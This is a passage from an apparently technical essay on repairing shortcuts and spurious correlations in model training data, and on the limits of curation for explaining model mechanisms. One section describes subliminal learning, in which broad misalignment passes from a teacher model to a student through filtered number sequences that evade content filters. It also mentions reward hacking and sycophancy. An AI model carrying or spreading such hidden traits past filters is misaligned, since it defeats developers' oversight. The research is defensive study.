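A developer can check whether a behaviour predates the repaired stage by testing the model as it was before that stage. If the earlier model already shows the behaviour, changing the later data can at best stop it from growing. For example, the SFT model already scored high on general sycophancy, and DPO changed the score little. Penalising sycophancy during DPO returned it roughly to the SFT level. A heavier penalty did not lower it further and made the model worse at other tasks.

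### What worked better than filtering

Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering with three methods that leave the data as they are. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. Inoculation prompting does the same with an instruction that asks for the trait, which the developer leaves out once training is over.

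To check that the methods work at all, the researchers planted traits in 5% of the SFT and DPO data. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the trained model did in about half of its answers to a set of standard tests. All four methods reduced the planted traits, although deleting individual words did little against diffuse ones such as cheerfulness.

Repairs had more mixed results on the faults that were in Dolci from the start. Deleting words and reward shaping both brought heavy formatting back close to its level before DPO, with little loss of accuracy. But the formats were linked, so a method aimed at bold type also changed how often the model used tables or emoji. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It could do more than filtering, which only removes pairs that weaken refusals,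 because a reward can strengthen refusals beyond what training on the data alone would.

The researchers had the least success with the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, such as flattery about physics. Their best method reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

### One shortcut in place of another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a dataset contains more than one shortcut. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars by body type. In the training pictures, both the background and an object beside the car predict the body type. Each type has 4,000 training pictures, so unequal class sizes could not explain the results.

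Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, both on UrbanCars and on ImageNet. On UrbanCars, they measured how much accuracy falls when only the background is unusual for the car, when only the other object in the image is, and when both are.

Alavi (2026) offers an explanation in *Peel, Don't Whack* using a simple linear classifier that adds up evidence. A feature that agrees with the label in a proportion $\rho$ of the training examples contributes $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is added when the feature points to the right label and subtracted when it points to the wrong one. The classifier is right if the total is above zero.

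Suppose that the shape of a bird is right 94% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. They contribute 2.75, 2.94 and 2.20. The table shows the totals for pictures in which the shape points to the right label, before and after a repair that makes the watermark useless as a clue:

| Picture | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 2.75 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 2.01 | 2.75 − 2.94 = −0.19 |
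| Only the watermark misleads | 2.75 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 3.49 | 2.75 + 2.94 = 5.69 |
| Both mislead | 2.75 − 2.94 − 2.20 = −2.39 | 2.75 − 2.94 = −0.19 |

The classifier used to get the pictures in the first row right because the watermark and the shape together outweighed the background. Without the watermark's contribution, it gets them wrong, although its lowest total has risen from −2.39 to −0.19. Alavi proves that in this model, repairing more shortcuts never makes the worst group worse, but it can make other groups worse.

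Alavi drafted the proofs with AI assistants, so it helps that the experiments agree with them. He trained a standard image network on bird photographs with both a misleading background and a misleading watermark. He repaired a shortcut by editing every training picture so that the feature no longer matched the label:

| Shortcuts repaired | Worst group | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads |
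|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 91.9% | 97.3% |
| Background | 93.4% | | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 85.8% | 86.2% | |
| Both | 98.2% | | |

Repairing the background improved accuracy on the worst group by 27 points but lowered it by almost four points elsewhere, a loss that someone who looked only at the worst group would miss. On UrbanCars, Alavi found that Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples a first network got wrong, closed the gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points. To catch such losses, evaluations should report accuracy for every combination of shortcuts.

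A test can also miss a shortcut when other shortcuts support the same answer. In another experiment, Alavi gave a network eight shortcuts for telling cats from dogs. Changing one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still favored the original one. In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed answers found none of the shortcuts. A test that measured changes in the network's confidence found all eight.

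### Edits that change the right answer

Rewriting an example may accidentally change its core feature while leaving the old label in place. Alavi simulated such errors by pasting in a bird of the other type without correcting the label. When only the background was repaired, a 5% rate of these errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Ravuru and Srivastava's audit of rewritten sentences found an error rate close to 5%.

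The damage is so large because the wrong edits make the bird's shape look unreliable while the watermark still predicts the label, so the network relies on the watermark again. On pictures with a swapped bird, it relied on the bird 90% of the time before the faulty repair and 18% of the time afterward. With both shortcuts repaired, the network tolerated more wrong edits. A developer can catch the problem before training by checking a random sample of each kind of edit. In Alavi's audit, all 50 sampled bird swaps were wrong, so the procedure discarded that kind of edit.

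### Balancing that collapses during training

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that reweighting by label, which had helped in Idrissi and colleagues' tests, can stop helping if training goes on long enough. On the blond-hair and toxic comments tasks, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing, whether the researchers drew examples with the rarer label more often or gave them more weight in the loss.

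Portraits of people with other hair colours outnumber portraits of blond people 5.71 to 1, so the network has to see each blond portrait 5.71 times as often as each of the others to see both labels equally often. Few of the blond portraits show men, and LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network memorises those few instead of learning what they have in common with the portraits of blond women.

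The two studies disagree mainly because of when training stopped. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose the best settings and stopping point. LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings and trained until the networks had almost completely fitted the data, which took about three times as many steps as usual on the blond-hair task. A developer without group labels is more likely to be in the situation LaBonte and colleagues tested.

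Discarding examples from the larger class avoids repeating examples from the smaller one, but whether it helps depends on which class the small group belongs to. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, so all of them are kept and they make up a larger share of the data. In Waterbirds, discarding lowers worst-group accuracy because landbirds on water belong to the larger class, so some of them are discarded.

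LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a compromise. They discarded examples from the larger class only until it was two or three times the size of the smaller one, then drew from both equally often. Averaged over three training runs, this gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and toxic comments (77.6%), while full discarding was best for blond hair (74.1%). Choosing the method by its accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices as worst-group accuracy on all three tasks.

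A developer who tests the model only at the end of training can easily miss this failure. Worst-group accuracy rises and then falls while the training loss keeps improving, so the developer should save copies of the model during training and test each one.

### Traits that a content filter cannot see

A filter can only remove examples that contain a visible sign of the unwanted trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's writing even when the text never refers to that trait.

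In the best-known experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), a "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out references to the trait. Broadly misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

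The "evil" numbers that Betley and colleagues used included 666 and others with bad associations, which a filter could look for. The owl result is harder to guard against because there is no comparable list of numbers to filter out.

Cloud and colleagues report that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. If the numbers contained an ordinary message about owls, a student built on another model should be able to learn it too. The signal must therefore depend on something the two models have in common, but the mechanism is still unclear, according to Nature Asia. The researchers also acknowledge that most of the traits they tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were very simple.

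It isn't certain how general the effect is. Researchers have found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. But Africa and Mani left it out of their experiments in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) because they could not produce it reliably across models and datasets. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

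Developers can use the condition about base models to test for hidden transmission and to repair it. If a trait survives filtering, they can train a different base model on the same filtered data. If that model doesn't acquire the trait, hidden transmission is a plausible cause, and they can have a model from another family write the data instead. This matters most to companies that train new models on the answers of old ones, as OpenAI did. Deleting every answer that mentions a goblin might not be enough if a goblin-prone model with the same base wrote the rest, though OpenAI published no experiment testing whether this happened.

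### Later training can undo a repair

Testing a model right after repairing its SFT data doesn't show how the finished model will behave, since DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others. Murray and colleagues tracked these habits through training by adding a suspected trigger to ordinary questions and measuring how much the behaviour increased. For example, they translated short English questions into Malay and counted how many more of the answers were very short. When asked in English how many planets there are, the model names all eight and mentions Pluto, but in Malay it gives only the number.

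In the same way, the models gave code without an introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and used one style of maths solution when the question had a long framing. Their habit of using SymPy for problems written in LaTeX persisted even after reinforcement learning on maths.

Murray and colleagues suspected that the preference pairs would help explain why a habit grew or shrank. Bhalla and colleagues' results on Dolci support this, since they predicted most of DPO's effect from the pairs alone. A developer could therefore check before DPO whether the pairs favour the behaviour that the SFT repair removed. Dolci's pairs weakened refusals in this way. In every model family tested, the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than after SFT.

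A larger model doesn't solve the problem, as even the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 had the habits. LaBonte and colleagues similarly found that larger image and text models had better worst-group accuracy only when the developer also balanced the classes suitably. Otherwise, size had no effect or lowered that accuracy.

Africa and Mani tested another kind of later training, called consistency training. It teaches a model to give similar outputs in related situations, using the model's own outputs instead of answers written by people. One version samples three answers and trains the model on the one to which it gives the highest probability. The researchers tried seven such methods on 108 models, after deliberately giving each model one of four faults.

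Consistency training had almost no systematic effect on a shortcut in rating restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" had ratings of 3 or 4, and the test reversed this link. Consistency training usually reduced broad misalignment and reward hacking (raising a score without doing the task). But it increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with decreases in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

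Picking the highest-scoring answer provably increases a fault if answers with higher scores are more likely to have it. If 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score highest, the top-scoring answer of three will be sycophantic $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%, of the time. If they always score lowest, the figure is $0.3^3$, or 3%. A shortcut like "ambiance" probably pushes all three answers to a review in the same direction, so selecting among them has little effect. In the experiments, much of the improvement also occurred when the models trained on their own answers without selection, which suggests that selection isn't the main cause. Even if a model answers consistently, it may be using the shortcut every time.

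### Should any single word predict the label?

All these failures raise the question of how much a curator should try to remove. Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. For single words, the ideal dataset would satisfy

$$P(y \mid \text{the text contains } w) = P(y)$$

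for every word $w$ and label $y$. "Excellent" may seem a fair clue that a film review is positive, but a reviewer can also write that the film was far from excellent. A model that understands the sentence doesn't need the word to be a clue on its own.

Gardner and colleagues also show that larger datasets are more likely to contain detectable violations. If a word appears in 100 texts and 55 are positive instead of the expected 50, the difference is one standard error and could easily be chance. With 5,500 positive texts out of 10,000, it is ten standard errors. To prevent such patterns, they suggest giving the people who write examples a picture instead of a text to work from, or random words to include.

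Schwartz and Stanovsky reply in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that a curator who balanced everything would also remove what the model has to learn. A dataset with four reviews shows the problem:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| good | positive |
| not good | negative |
| bad | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the three words appears equally often with both labels, so the dataset meets the strict condition, but a model can still learn the task from pairs of words. Pairs can also be spurious, and the sums that Claude Haiku denied suggest that triggers are sometimes combinations. If the curator balanced the pairs too, "not good" would have to be labeled positive half the time, and the model would have nothing left to learn.

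The strict condition therefore doesn't destroy the task by itself, but it doesn't guarantee a clean dataset either. Meeting it for a whole vocabulary is also impossible in practice. To balance one short list of negation words in MNLI, Idrissi and colleagues had to discard about 96% of the pairs, for little gain.

Rewriting makes broad balancing more practical. Alavi trained a model on MNLI with 12 kinds of rewrite, without first working out which ones mattered. The model's accuracy on a test designed to catch surface rules rose from 59.0% to 64.7%, which was at least as good as when he selected the rewrites. This is evidence for Gardner and colleagues' approach, though the gain is modest.

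Another of Alavi's experiments shows that balancing can lower accuracy in some groups. In a version of the cat and dog task with four shortcuts, the network could get only about 73% right from the animal alone. Repairing more of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups that, under the theory, it should not have affected, and most of the drop came when he repaired the last one. The shortcuts had been helping the network classify pictures in which it couldn't recognise the animal. If the core feature is hard to learn, removing every other clue makes the model fairer across groups but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

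Gardner and colleagues' condition is thus more useful for finding suspicious words than as a target for the finished dataset. Someone still has to decide which of those words to balance. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite work by Eisenstein that similarly concluded that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject.

### Checks after a repair

1. Reword the trigger. If the new training examples ask "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?", the test should also ask who invented it and whether Franklin did. A model that passes only in the original wording has learned an exception for that wording.
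2. Test enough counterexamples in every group. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). It takes about 300 correct answers in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.
3. Test the behaviour that should remain. A model that has stopped denying true inventions should still reject false ones. A repair to refusals needs harmful requests, harmless ones, and harmless ones that sound harmful.
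4. Measure the other known shortcuts before and after, alone and in combination, and record changes in confidence as well as changed answers. A group that gets worse while the worst group improves points to a shortcut that used to compensate for another.
5. Repeat the whole repair with several random seeds. When Alavi had software find and edit the shortcuts in UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three runs, so a single run could have made the same method look much better or worse.
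6. Test the model before the repaired stage, at several points during it and after every later stage. A behaviour that was there beforehand calls for a repair to earlier data. If it returns afterwards, the developer should look for the cause in the data or reward of the stage where it came back.

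## What a repaired model still leaves unexplained

A repaired model can pass all of these checks without anyone knowing how it arrives at its answers. The checks compare outputs. Curation also works through outputs, because training rewards a model for matching the examples. Curation can therefore make a model behave as expected without showing which features and internal steps produce the behaviour.

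### The argument in three steps

1. Training on curated data constrains the model's outputs on inputs like those in the data.
2. Many internal solutions, which use different features and steps, can satisfy that constraint equally well.
3. So the fact that a model satisfies the constraint doesn't tell anyone which solution it uses.

The loss on an example depends only on the model's output. Balancing the Waterbirds groups removes the reward for using the background, but the loss doesn't penalize the network for computing what the background is.

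Most of the weight rests on the claim that many solutions fit. If only one did, anyone who knew the data could in principle work out the mechanism. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a model of an epidemic that has just two unknowns. Each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at the start and stays infectious for $D$ days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

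$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early case counts determine the difference $\beta - 1/D$ but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$. The two versions fit the early weeks equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic about 6% of the population is infected at once in the first and about 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, some of the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of $D$.

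A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. A large network has millions of parameters, so it has far more room for such differences than a model with two.

### Same data, same score, different models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not help predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

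On average, the predictions of two copies also differed on 16% of the ordinary test pictures and 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

Models trained on identical data can also differ in how strongly they learn a shortcut. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared the ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the ratings for the same pairs when "a man" replaced "a woman". On the ordinary test, the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models had learned a much stronger gender shortcut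 than others.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which many solutions fit the training data, from a structural conflict, in which a model can get the best score only by using the spurious feature. Their example of a structural conflict is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which might have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so ignoring them would have reduced accuracy. A curator can remove this conflict by removing the marks, but underspecification can remain because the cleaned data may still fit many solutions.

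A developer could add each stress test to the requirements, for instance by also training on pixelated pictures. This rules out some solutions and is worth doing for any condition that users will meet, but it only covers conditions that somebody has thought of. Models can also get similar scores on a stress test while relying on different features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes such a case for MNLI, the sentence-pair task. A simple classifier fitted to a network's final features had similar worst-group accuracy whether or not the features were first rescaled to vary equally, but with rescaling it relied on less prominent features.

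### A repair that leaves the representation alone

Most of an image classifier's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called the representation. The last layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that changing only the last layer can repair a shortcut.

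They trained a network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data. Then they discarded its last layer, froze the rest, and trained a new last layer on a small set in which all groups were the same size. They took this set from the validation data, repeated the step with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
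|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The new training changed only the last layer, so the representation is the same as before. The Waterbirds network still computes whatever it did about the background, but the last layer now gives it less weight.

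This works because the original network had learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without any retraining. For a network trained with no counterexamples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped, but the researchers found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

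The finding also qualifies the earlier evidence on simplicity bias, in which Shah and colleagues' networks seemed to ignore the complex half of each picture. Kirichenko and colleagues tested similar pictures and found that the network's representation usually contained the complex feature even when its answers did not depend on it. The feature was hardest to recover in Shah and colleagues' original setting, where the digits appeared above cars and trucks and the training data contained no counterexamples.

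Different repairs can produce nearly the same score. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer gave 92.9% accuracy on the worst group, and training the whole network to reduce the worst group's loss gave 91.4%. We can't tell from these scores whether a network has stopped computing the background or has only stopped giving it weight. Kirichenko and colleagues know that their network still computes it because they froze the representation, but a developer who retrains a whole model on curated data doesn't know which has happened.

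Retraining only the last layer cannot fix everything. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape, and a standard network classified by shape only 21.4% of the time when the two conflicted. Training a new last layer on pictures without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained on such pictures from the start reached 81.4%. Some repairs evidently need a different representation, but a developer has to look inside the model to find out whether a given repair produced one.

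### Features that survive a repair

One way to look inside is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature from the representation. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, used one to look for gender in networks trained on the blond-hair task. They also froze each network and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data, to see whether the shortcut would come back:

| Training | Worst group, own last layer | Worst group, new last layer | Gender read correctly by the probe |
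|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | about 90–93% |
| On the worst group's loss | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| On the worst group's loss, with a penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

By its own score, the network in the second row had been repaired. With a new last layer, it did hardly better than the network that nobody had repaired. The penalty in the third row acts on the representation during training:

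$$L = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\lVert \mu_{c,1} - \mu_{c,0} \rVert^2}{d}$$

Here $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ are the average representations of men and women in class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes, and $d$ is the length of the representation. The penalty pulls the averages together, so that the last layer receives more similar representations for blond men and blond women. It requires gender labels, and it doesn't erase gender completely, since two groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways.

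The two repaired networks are less than two points apart on the standard test but more than 23 points apart with a new last layer. Anyone who reuses a repaired model and trains it further on uncurated data could therefore bring the old shortcut back, even if the model passed every test when it was repaired.

Deng and colleagues warn against reading too much into the probe, which shows that the information is available in the representation but not that the network's own last layer uses it. A person can notice the background of a photograph and still name the bird by its beak. The test with a new last layer doesn't measure only gender information either, because the training method and the amount of useful signal about hair can also affect the result.

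*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) also found that networks trained to minimize the worst group's loss still had high bias scores despite good accuracy across groups, and suggested that such training may adjust the last layer instead of the representation. Direct edits to a representation can leave a feature behind, too. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested a method that replaces the 100 numbers thought to carry most of the information about gender, race or age in the representation of a face. Simple classifiers could still identify these attributes afterward, and their performance fell by less than 1%.

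A model can encode a spurious feature even when its behaviour needs no repair. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training pictures, position matched shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. On a test set without this link, the network did slightly better than one trained without it, but its representation still partly grouped the pictures by position.

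Knowing that a repaired network uses the bird would still not tell us which features of the bird it uses. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) examined a Waterbirds network trained on the worst group's loss by generating altered pictures that changed its prediction. The alterations shrank the bird's nostrils, which suggests that the network associated large nostrils with waterbirds. Swapping backgrounds would not reveal this, because nostrils are part of the bird. An ornithologist would have to judge whether they are a sensible clue. In the blond-hair task, the same kind of training slightly overcorrected, turning a negative link between blond hair and being male into a slightly positive one.

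### What a data ablation does explain

Someone could object that a data ablation is a good explanation. When Murray and colleagues removed "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's training data, the retrained model never used the phrase. Changing the supposed cause changed the effect, which is the usual standard for a causal explanation in the sciences. An epidemiologist can likewise trace an outbreak to a water pump without knowing how the bacterium makes people ill.

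An explanation by data also answers the question most users would ask, which is why a chatbot has a strange habit. "It learned from thousands of answers that ended this way" is more informative than a list of the internal numbers that led to the phrase. A complete account of those numbers would leave out the dataset. An explanation by data can also be used to predict how a model will respond to new inputs. For example, Murray and colleagues correctly predicted that writing a problem in LaTeX would make Tülu 3 use SymPy more.

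These points are correct, and they limit what the argument about underspecification can establish. An ablation explains why this model has a habit that a model trained on other data lacks, but not how the model gets from a particular prompt to the phrase. OpenAI's account of the goblins, for instance, leaves that second question open.

Suppose an ablation shows where a model's denials that Franklin invented the lightning rod came from, and a developer stops them by adding questions about real inventions. The model may now check the claim against facts it learned in training, or it may have learned to agree whenever the inventor is famous. If all the added questions are about famous inventors, both rules fit them. The ablation can't show which rule the model learned, because it explains only the behaviour that the repair removed.

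Some methods connect explanations based on training data with explanations based on a model's internals. For example, Xiao and Aranguri used a probing vector for data attribution, and this vector links training examples to a direction in the model's activations. Other researchers want to go further and calculate which data would produce a chosen internal structure.

### Choosing data to get a particular algorithm

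*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes a way to calculate the training data that should produce a desired internal structure in a model. Interpretability research works in the opposite direction, starting from a trained model and trying to work out its structure.

The method describes the model's internal structure by a list of measurements $\mu$, and the mix of training data by a list of weights $h$. A small change in the data changes the structure according to

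$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

The matrix $\chi$ contains the susceptibilities. Each entry says how much one measurement changes when one kind of example gets slightly more weight. Researchers can estimate these entries from a trained model by making many small random changes to its parameters and recording how the losses on different examples vary together. To find the data for a desired change in structure, they invert the equation:

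$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The symbol $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. Take one measurement and two kinds of example, with susceptibilities of 2 and 1. To raise the measurement by 0.5, the two weights increase by 0.2 and 0.1, since $2 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. If no mix of available examples affects a structure, the equation cannot produce it.

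Wang and Murfet tested this with a small network that has to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, like "(())". The training data underspecify the task because they leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, like "))((". An algorithm that checks the nesting and one that only counts the brackets therefore both get every training example right. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which algorithm it has learned, because only the counting algorithm accepts them.

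The measurement in this experiment is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes how precisely training has to set the parameters for a solution to work. A lower value means a simpler solution. Let A and B be two solutions that fit $n$ examples equally well. In the theory behind the method, the odds in favour of A are roughly

$$n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}$$

With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, A is about a thousand times as probable as B. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible parameters by how well they fit. Some evidence suggests that gradient descent behaves similarly, but this has not been proven.

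To favour the nesting algorithm, the curator should therefore give more weight to examples that make counting more complex relative to nesting. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change in the weight of example $x$ is proportional to

$$\chi_x^{\text{count}} - \chi_x^{\text{nest}}$$

The examples with the largest differences turned out to be recognisable. Some strings were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and these made nesting more complex. Others had nearly equal numbers of brackets but spent most of their length with more closing than opening ones. Wang and Murfet generated more of each type and trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

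| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| More strings with almost equal numbers | 49.7% |

With the almost nested strings added, all 100 networks learned to count. With the almost equal strings added, more networks than before learned to check the nesting, but far from all.

Both algorithms give each added string the same, correct label, so none of the strings was a counterexample in the usual sense. A curator who looked only for strings on which the algorithms disagree would have had no reason to add them. Yet the choice of data affected which algorithm the networks learned, in a way that no check on labels or correlations would have detected.

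The almost equal strings also worked for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had chosen them to make counting more complex, but when they measured the result, both algorithms had become simpler, nesting more than counting. Because the networks still changed in the predicted direction, only the internal measurement showed that the explanation was wrong. The researchers suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for an equation that is exact only for very small ones.

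In a second experiment, the researchers used a language model with 3 million parameters. It contains a circuit, a group of cooperating parts, that continues a phrase by looking up how it continued earlier in the text. The circuit hardly formed when the researchers gave no weight to the words that most encourage it, and it formed earlier and became stronger when they multiplied the weight of those words by four.

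### How far such accounts reach

*Patterning* carries out part of a programme that Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) set out in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Most methods for making AI systems behave as intended change the data and then check the behaviour, without an understanding of the structure that connects them. *You Are What You Eat* calls for researchers to learn both to "read" this structure and to "write" it through the data.

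They also point out that a model may learn the wrong solution even if the data single out the right one. Suppose a simple solution has a slightly higher loss than the intended one, by $\Delta\ell$, but a lower learning coefficient, by $\Delta\lambda$. In the Bayesian theory, the simple solution is preferred as long as

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

If the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its coefficient is lower by 10, the right-hand side is 1,000, and the simple solution is favored until there are about 9,100 examples. A model trained on perfectly curated data can therefore still learn a shortcut if there are too few examples.

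Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections. One is that trial and error has been enough so far. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed a theory of heat to make them safe at extreme pressures. The other is that large networks may be too complicated to understand. They concede that understanding networks well enough for safety may be out of reach, but point to the many interpretable features that sparse autoencoders have found in large language models.

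These accounts show that a curator can sometimes predict from the training data which algorithm a network will probably learn. But Wang and Murfet already knew both bracket algorithms and had trained networks that used each one, so they could measure the susceptibilities. Nobody has such a list of possible algorithms for a chat model that has stopped denying true inventions. Wang and Murfet also note that their estimates take a lot of computation, that their tasks were simple, and that the connection between their measurements and properties such as safety needs more research. So their work doesn't refute the claim that curation alone leaves the mechanism open. It shows that a developer would also have to measure the model's internal structure to identify the mechanism.

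### A dangerous rule that good accuracy hid

A developer who cares only about behaviour may still need to know how a model works, because some faults don't appear in any ordinary test. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a system that learned readable rules from the same data learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

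The pattern was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals considered them to be in such danger that they often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk of dying. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided not to use it because they didn't know what other rules of this kind it might contain.

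Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that people can read. It calculates the probability of death $p$ by adding up separate contributions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each $f_j$ depends on one feature, such as age or asthma, and each $f_{jk}$ on a pair of features. A doctor can look at a graph of every contribution. The asthma rule appeared again, but this time the experts could see it and remove or redraw that one contribution without changing the others.

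The tests described earlier would probably have missed the rule, so somebody had to see it to know that there was anything to fix. A model that predicts a low risk for patients with asthma is accurate on them, so neither average nor worst-group accuracy would drop. An audit of the dataset could list asthma as informative, but asthma is a medical fact about the patient and looks like a legitimate clue. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is a structural conflict, because the model that fits the records best has to include the misleading link. The records contained few patients with asthma who had gone without intensive care, so a curator could not have fixed the data by reweighting.

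Neural networks don't offer such graphs, but a partial view of how they work inside can also help a curator. O'Mahony and colleagues looked at pictures for which their network was uncertain about a class. The pictures it most confidently classified as squares did not reveal that it also used position. Of six uncertain pictures, three showed other shapes on the left, where squares usually appeared in training, and others showed squares in unusual places. Their method uses such uncertain examples to find wrong labels and counterexamples, then retrains the last layer on a selection of them, without group labels.

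*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) started with a Waterbirds classifier that Just Train Twice, a data-based repair, had already improved. It then repaired the model's mechanism by correcting particular attention heads, which pass information between parts of the input. In one comparison, this raised the classifier's result from 72.3% to 86.4%.

An edit based on a wrong guess about a model's internal workings can also make the model worse. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that use a language model to name unwanted attributes, then edit the representation to try to remove them. On UrbanCars, a simple classifier's worst-group accuracy was 38.7% without these edits and between 3.2% and 11.3% with them. Overall accuracy also fell.

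### Readable models or thoroughly tested ones

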